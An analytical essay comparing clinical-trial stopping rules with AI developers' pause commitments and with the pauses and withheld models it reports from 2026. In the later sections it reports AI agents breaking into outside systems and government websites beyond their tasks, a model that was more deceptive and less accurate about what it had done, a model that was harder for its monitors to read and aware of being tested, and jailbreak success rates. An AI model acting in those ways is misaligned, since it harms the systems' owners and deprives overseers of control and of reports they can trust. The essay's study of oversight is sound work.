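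If a more capable model can be safer, as some newer models have been in tests, a two-by-two grid has six possible orderings instead of two.

Having few AI models to test makes the interaction hard to estimate. Mozgunov, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Using an Interaction Parameter in Model-Based Phase I Trials for Combination Treatments*, describe a debate over whether trials of 20 to 60 patients can support statistical models with four to six parameters. The logistic model without an interaction term did best in Barnett and colleagues' simulations, so leaving the term out can be reasonable for drugs. It would be disastrous on the invented AI grid, where the five cells along the edges all have a 1% rate. A model without interaction fitted to those cells would predict 1% everywhere, including the cell where the true rate is 60%. Adding the term wouldn't help until the developer had results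 from cells where both quantities were raised, because the edge cells carry no information about β₃.

A developer with three models can't fit that surface reliably, but the waterfall approach doesn't require it. That approach uses only results from the current model, which the developer can collect in large numbers at each level of permissions. It doesn't forecast results for the next model, which must start again at the lowest level.

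## Conditional pause commitments as stopping rules

Starting each new model at the lowest permissions protects people only if the developer keeps it there when the results are bad. Drug trials use stopping rules for this, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's promise to pause under stated conditions. A complete stopping rule has five parts:

- a trigger, which is the event or result that sets the rule off
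- a measurement, which is how staff find out that the trigger has occurred
- an action, which is what they must stop
- a decision-maker, who applies the rule
- a condition for resuming

Under the European rule for healthy volunteers, the protocol requires investigators to stop dosing after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused. Staff look for such a reaction throughout the observation window, and if one occurs, the investigators have little to decide. If a trial in the European Union is halted for the volunteers' safety, it can restart only after the authorities approve a substantial change to it.

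A conditional pause commitment can fail even when everyone follows it, if part of the rule is missing. It needs a good measurement, or nobody will know that the trigger has occurred. It also needs a condition for resuming, because otherwise the pause lasts until someone senior becomes impatient and ends it.

### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the AI version of a stopping rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In one of his examples, the developer of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would first have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help.

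A model's ability triggers the pause, so the developer can act before anyone is hurt. Under the commitment, the pause ends when the protections are ready. Each company's own policy determines how the ability is measured and who decides.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early company policies and found conditions for halting development and deployment in all of them. Those companies had said only that they intended to explore outside oversight.

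### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to a full stopping rule, which the company applied to itself. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and it scheduled tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute. Training could resume once the safeguards were ready.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that the October 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The revision also required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, so unclear evidence now counted against going ahead.

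Anthropic's pause commitment always had exceptions. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. By 2025 it could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and made the world much more dangerous anyway.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is stricter. Under it, developers should make a strong argument that their models won't contribute to specific catastrophes, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following this list unilaterally.

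An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. It covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace a large, elite group of researchers, or enormously speed up its work, in fields such as weapons development or AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads and no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
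| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The appendix leaves out the last situation, the one that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. The measurement is also weak, because Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals' secret, unreleased models to know whether it must delay, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

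Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still separates company plans from industry recommendations but defines "highly capable" more exactly. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The definition also applies if the rate of AI progress doubles relative to both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold.

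Anthropic may be close to meeting that second test, given METR's estimate that AI has helped the company roughly double its pace on well-specified tasks. Those tasks are narrower than the overall capability in Anthropic's definition, so the estimate doesn't show that the company has met the test. Even if Anthropic did meet it, the appendix as worded in version 3.0 would not require the company to wait while a less careful rival was close behind.

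### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that its capability thresholds were ambiguous and that safety rules were progressing slowly in Washington, where politicians had come to favour competitiveness and growth.

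A single company may also be unable to provide some protections on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If the old policy had demanded such protection, Anthropic might have had to start a pause it could not end.

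Critics call the rewrite a broken promise, and the wording of the earlier policies supports them. For more than two years Anthropic had told its employees and the public that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise before keeping it had come to require a large sacrifice. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the competitive situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A stopping rule matters most when stopping is hard. A regulator would not let a drug company delete one because a rival's trial was less careful.

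Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the rewrite. He thought companies should be able to admit that a policy isn't working and change it, and that punishing them for this would make them reluctant to try. Drug companies also amend their protocols when they learn something, but somebody outside the company has to approve any substantial amendment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the company's own board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic issued four more versions within five months of version 3.0.

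A lone pause could backfire, depending on how much it changes other companies' behaviour. Suppose Anthropic's models add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add two points. If the rivals' risk stayed the same, a pause by Anthropic would lower the total from 2.5% to 2%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the rivals' risk rose by more than a quarter. That could happen if Anthropic's research and example keep other companies careful, but nobody has measured the effect.

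Every company can make the same argument. If ten developers each add half a percentage point of yearly risk, each can correctly claim that its own pause would hardly matter, yet together they create a yearly risk of about 5%. Anthropic partly guards against this. When it relies heavily on this argument to go ahead, it must compare itself with competitors in its published risk report, and both the board and the trust must explicitly approve. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms.

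### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind made a promise as broad as Anthropic's first one. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI admitted its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them. The table compares the two companies' 2025 texts.

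| Part of the rule | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical capability | A model reaches an alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a dangerous level |
| Measurement | Tests of capability, which staff then interpret | Regular early-warning tests |
| Action | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Staff write a response plan |
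| Decision-maker | An internal safety group advises and company leaders decide, with oversight by a board committee | Internal safety councils review and approve the plan |
| Condition for going ahead | Leaders accept that the safeguards are sufficient | For a general release, a council accepts the argument that the model is safe |
| Effect of competitors | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google's adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

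*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, describes the internal bodies. OpenAI's rule applies earlier in development. When a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by finishing its own document.

Both companies leave themselves room to respond to rivals. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's assurance that its protections would stay at "a level more protective". This only commits OpenAI to being safer than the least careful company, and that may not be safe enough.

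### What happens when the evidence is unclear

In a dose-escalation trial, the review group must approve each increase, so the dose stays where it is if a result is missing or confusing. Under most AI commitments, the company continues unless someone shows that a trigger has occurred. Clinical rules sometimes let work proceed by default too. In the United States, a company can start a new trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, although it also needs approval from an ethics board.

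The two defaults give the same answer when the evidence is clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test gives these results:

| Test result | Out of 100 dangerous models | Out of 100 safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 10 |
| Unclear | 30 | 40 |
| Safe | 10 | 50 |

A company that proceeds by default releases 40 of the dangerous models and holds back 10 of the safe ones. One that holds by default releases only 10 of the dangerous models but holds back 50 of the safe ones.

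Which default is better depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If one model in 20 is dangerous, testing 1,000 models gives unclear results for 15 dangerous models and 380 safe ones. Holding all of these models delays about 25 safe ones for each dangerous one it catches. The delay is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 25 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. This is easy to believe if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but not if it sometimes gets a recipe wrong.

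The default also affects how hard a company tries to get clear results. A developer that must hold when a test is ambiguous has a strong reason to pay for a better test. If it can proceed by default, it gains nothing commercially from resolving the ambiguity. A company can err on the side of caution without a rule, as Anthropic did with its biological safeguards, but it can also choose differently next time.

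### Safety documents before training continues

OpenAI moved towards the clinical default on 28 September 2026, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries use safety cases, and OpenAI wants to apply them to training as well as to release.

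*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure that starts with a document, which must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A second person then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

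Individual vetoes make a stop more likely than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority would do so only half the time. In practice the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so their judgements won't be independent. If they always made the same mistakes, three vetoes would catch no more flaws than one. The dissenting report should help, since it gives them something to read besides the training team's argument.

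The guidelines also include a stopping rule for runs already under way. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically, as a trial would. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them, and it called full safety cases an aspiration.

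OpenAI later proposed extending a similar idea to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that every leading developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed capability limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what would count as passing.

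### Who can order a stop

A drug company designs its trial, pays for it and profits if it succeeds, but regulators and an ethics committee must allow the trial to start and can halt it against the company's wishes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. Outside reviewers comment on some risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously, but neither group can stop a training run.

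State law adds some outside enforcement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the state can enforce a commitment only while the company keeps it in the framework. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

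In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators who can only warn or publish are auditors without control. They propose placing a supervisor inside each leading company who could stop it from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and would be paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute.

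They also want each company to publish a list of required checks before it takes a major step, and to hold by default until it has completed them. This would help prevent what they call review debt, where a company starts on the next model before it has assessed the problems of the last one. A company could publish its list immediately, but only a contract or a law would make it binding.

The paper gives a useful test for stopping powers, which is whether anyone has ever used or rehearsed them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor could fail in the same way, particularly if a stop would cost a company billions of dollars and the evidence was unclear. Three of the four people who wrote the paper work on tools for reviewing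 decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such procedures, but their argument about authority doesn't depend on those tools.

### The trouble with agreeing to pause together

If a lone pause mainly helps rivals, companies could try to pause together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back new products looks much like an agreement to limit output.

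A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned its engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court answered that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is bad for safety. Judges treat shared technical standards more leniently, so an agreement on how to test models would probably be legally safer than an agreement to stop training them.

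Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract whose limits on training would take effect only once enough companies had joined, so that the first to sign isn't put at a disadvantage. This solves the competitive problem by turning separate promises into an agreement between rivals, the kind of arrangement that gets the closest scrutiny under antitrust law. Under its own appendix, Anthropic avoids the antitrust problem by deciding alone, but it then has to guess what its rivals are doing.

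A joint pause needs some help from the state. Companies may lobby together for a law and all obey it once it passes, or a government could exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law.

### Legal powers to block training

Amodei wants Congress to provide that help. In his November 2026 essay, he names five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Government or licensed private testers could block internal training as well as releases, whereas his June proposal had concentrated on releases.

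Two of these principles would work as stopping rules, with opposite defaults. The speed limit requires a pause by default, because every significantly more capable model must wait before anyone uses it to improve the next one. The pacing rule is closer to an if-then commitment, which lets development continue by default. If a model passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, it could not go on to further training or deployment. The rule would depend on where the thresholds are set and what counts as a matching gain, but Parekh's summary gives no figures for either.

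Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He describes Anthropic's own recent steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. One of them was to postpone training its next model until at least January. According to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. That is a condition for resuming, but Anthropic hasn't said what would satisfy it, and it will judge the result itself.

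A legal power to block training would give that judgement to officials. They could use it to favour a company they like, or refuse every difficult case because the public blames them for disasters but seldom for delayed cures. Drug regulators face the same temptation. Legislators could reduce these risks by requiring written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the supervisors they propose, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

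## The pauses and withheld models of 2026 compared with a trial protocol

Between July and November 2026, without waiting for such a law, OpenAI paused or withheld work on its most advanced models at least four times, and Anthropic disclosed three delays. In June, a US government order had already led Anthropic to switch off a model it had just released. Each of these decisions can be compared with a trial's stopping rule.

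### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI first stopped work after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a safer way to execute code, then reviewed the affected projects one by one to decide which could resume.

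OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it announced the pause on 18 August, the company described it as already over, though some news reports gave the impression that it began that day. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) calls it a pause in testing and adds that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began, so outsiders don't know the pause's dates.

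The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained at a smaller scale to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This was the closest OpenAI came to dose escalation, because it stepped down to smaller runs before going back up. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August. If the hold began with the security alert of 19 July, it lasted 40 days.

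OpenAI cited no earlier rule that required these pauses. In the weeks after the break-in, while the work was on hold, it wrote the security requirements for resuming. They included stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and networks in which one compromised program can't reach the internet by itself. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI approved its own requirements, whereas a drug company that rewrote its safety procedures during a halt would need a regulator to approve them before it could resume dosing.

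The company spent the two weeks repairing its systems, so the pause wasn't an observation window. Its review of old runs, which uncovered the Medicare breach, was closer to one, but it covered events from before the pause.

### Critical on 1 September, released on 3 September

The pauses overlapped with the testing of a new model, Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
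| 28 August | Restarted the large training run, for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to the public |
| Week of 21 September | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The sequence began when tests and expert assessments left OpenAI unable to rule out Critical ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore acted before its Preparedness Framework strictly required it to. In effect, it paused by default, as a drug trial would after an unclear result. The pause was partial, because Astra work that met the new controls could continue.

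Later tests removed the doubt. In one, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test on 20 recent flaws in browser software, it found and exploited two more that nobody had known about.

OpenAI released the model two days after publishing this finding and 27 days after its first warning. The framework permits this because it requires sufficient safeguards, not a minimum period of observing them in use. OpenAI's announcements don't include its internal safety group's recommendation.

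OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten independent methods would still have about a 60% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, so much depends on the filters around the model. OpenAI also simulated the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added decoy targets. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

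OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If, hypothetically, monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which staff told it to do so. Still, fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model has become harder to monitor.

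OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. The news site Transformer interpreted the same results as showing that researchers can't understand or confidently control Astra, and noted that the model is remarkably aware of being tested. That awareness especially weakens the decoy result, because a model that recognizes a possible trap may avoid it for that reason.

Access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities began with a small group of testers. The public was the first sizeable outside cohort for its other abilities.

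### GPT-6.1 Astra misses the bar

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

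GPT-6.1 had also become more persistent at completing tasks (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can lead the agent to keep going when it should stop.

This decision looks more like a trial than any of OpenAI's others. A test result blocked the next step before the public was exposed, and users stayed on the previous model. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" implies that OpenAI had a bar, but none of these accounts gives a figure for it.

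The missing figure matters because test results vary by chance. Suppose a new model is as well aligned as the old one, and luck decides which scores higher on each test. The new model would do worse on both of two tests 25% of the time, and on at least two of ten tests 99% of the time. OpenAI presumably saw differences too large to blame on luck, but a rule that outsiders could check would have to state in advance how many tests count and how much worse a model may score.

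The academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli found it strange that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to do harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

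Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying cause. This warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. A good score on the same two evaluations would be weak evidence that the cause was fixed, much weaker than a good score on new tests of the same behaviour.

The training pause in the week of 21 September is harder to interpret. Beaumont reports that it came after OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that nobody outside the company can check.

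Public attention may have done as much as the evidence to trigger the pause. If the Medicare breach was one of those cases, OpenAI's staff had documented it by 12 August. The company then restarted its large training run, released GPT-6 Astra, and paused training only after the breach became public. OpenAI's review may also have found further cases in September that made the problem look worse.

### What Anthropic delayed

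Reports differ on the six-week delay that Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November. Johnson writes that it applied to the release of Anthropic's latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes it both as a delay to the release and as a delay to training.

In an essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz both give the same account. For example, moving a run from 20 November to 1 January would delay it by exactly six weeks.

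Johnson quotes the essay's description of two other delays. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the quoted passage, Amodei does not say how long either delay lasted.

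The release pause has a recognisable trigger, since Anthropic measured its safeguards and found them inadequate. Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. This is a sensible precaution, similar to a sponsor postponing a trial because its clinic isn't ready, but a company that imposes a delay without a trigger can also end it without one.

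Nolan reports rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nothing published connects this to the training delay, but a model with this ability is more dangerous if its weights are stolen.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a company using a public promise as cover would risk being exposed by its own staff. METR's embedded evaluators could help settle the question by comparing the original schedule with the new one.

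Anthropic also took steps that are harder to fake. Nolan reports that it indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff from teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers could slow development for longer than six weeks, unless AI takes over their previous work.

Amodei's essay contains one more stopping rule, in parentheses. He believes that companies can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the essay's most far-reaching promise, but he gives no measurement that would show when the belief had become false.

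### The order on Claude Fable 5

Three days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the US government issued an order to bar foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic's defence of the model responded to a reported jailbreak, which probably prompted the order.

A regulator that halts a drug trial protects the people taking the drug. This order sorted users by nationality, which would make no sense for a toxic drug. Sorting users makes more sense when the risk is misuse, because the danger depends on who the user is, but nationality is a crude way to identify attackers. A foreign hospital would lose access while a criminal in the United States could keep it.

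The order showed that a government could quickly stop a released model, and that a hosted model could be withdrawn. It did not take the Fable line off the market for good, since Fable 5.2 was among the strongest public models by November.

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, Stan reported. By August, OpenAI also faced a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A drug company, by contrast, knows before applying what a regulator will examine.

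### Eight halts beside a trial protocol

The table sets the cases beside a trial in healthy volunteers. "None" marks an empty cell.

| Case | Dose | Cohort | Window | Limiting event | Rule written beforehand | Authority | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Milligrams | A sentinel, then a small group | Fixed in the protocol | One serious reaction the drug may have caused | Yes | Investigators stop, regulators approve a restart | A change that regulators approve |
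| OpenAI's summer training pause | Reinforcement learning | None | None | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited | OpenAI | Requirements written during the pause |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Cybersecurity ability | Testers first, for advanced cyber work only | None | Critical ability not ruled out | Yes | OpenAI | Stricter controls, then safeguards OpenAI judged sufficient |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Training of its most advanced models | None | None | Agents exceeded their instructions | None cited | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards |
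| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | A new model | No public users | None | Worse results on two evaluations | A bar, with no published figure | OpenAI | None, as GPT-6.2 replaced it |
| Anthropic's release pause | Breadth of release | Public held back | None | Inadequate misuse classifiers | A standard, with no published figure | Anthropic | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic's internal limits | Internal use | Employees, with limited use | None | None named | None cited | Anthropic | More testing and stronger monitoring |
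| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The next pretraining run | None | None | None | None, as the standard was new | Anthropic | Satisfaction with progress by January |
| US order on Fable 5 | Breadth of release | Foreign nationals excluded | None | Probably a reported jailbreak | No federal law for blocking dangerous models | US government | The government's agreement |

The developers did best on limiting events. In six of the eight cases, an identifiable incident or result counted against continuing. But only OpenAI's limits on Astra followed a published rule that named the trigger beforehand. The GPT-6.1 decision and Anthropic's release pause may have followed similar internal rules, which the companies could easily show by publishing the figures.

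The window column is empty for every AI case. Several halts had a definite length, but the companies used the time to build safeguards or strengthen security. Nobody exposed a small group to the new model, waited a fixed number of days and then counted harms. This would have been impossible during the pretraining delay because the model didn't exist yet. OpenAI could have done it with GPT-6 Astra after 1 September by giving a few thousand ordinary users access a month before everyone else.

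Someone had authority in every case. In seven, it was the company that built the model, which also judged whether it had met the condition for resuming. An outsider held that power only in the case of the Fable 5 order.

### Do developers stop when the evidence turns bad?

AI companies sometimes stop alone, even to their own disadvantage, which counts against the claim that competition makes this impossible. OpenAI gave up an October launch in the same autumn that Google released four models in seven weeks. In August, OpenAI had held back work on Astra because of an ambiguous result. Sam Altman wrote at the time that the field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported.

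Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI continued or resumed testing after each of the warnings in May and early July. Outsiders know about those decisions only because the break-in led to an investigation. Companies announce their pauses but rarely disclose that they continued after a warning, so a list of known halts makes developers look more cautious than they are.

All these stops were also compatible with faster development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR used data from mid-August to late October to estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown during that period.

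A six-week pause would offset little of a doubling in the speed of progress. At double speed, a year brings as much progress as 104 weeks at the old rate. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 would still bring 92 weeks' worth, 77% more than a full year at the old rate. Anthropic would have to stop for half the year to cancel out the acceleration. Its actual delay affects only pretraining, so other work can continue.

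METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has slowed down, because it covers a period before the pretraining delay and possibly before most of the staff transfers. A rate measured next spring would be better evidence. OpenAI's pauses may also have prevented incidents that nobody can count.

Investors didn't seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. One day's rise is poor evidence of motive and doesn't show that the delay was insincere. It does suggest that investors expected the delay to cost the company little, so the delay isn't evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a pause made its shares fall.

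Pressure from staff and the public probably explains some of these decisions. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who considered OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort but thought more of the company's researchers would have left without one. Several of its safety leaders had already gone. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Such pressure can make a company stop, but only if staff and the public learn about the danger in time.

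The halts of 2026 are therefore good evidence that developers will pause for a few weeks after a serious incident or a failed test, especially when they know how to fix the problem. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for six months, or without knowing how to make the next model safe. Anthropic may face a small version of that choice in January, when it will have to decide whether to extend its delay if its security and alignment work isn't finished. It has published no standard by which others could judge that decision.
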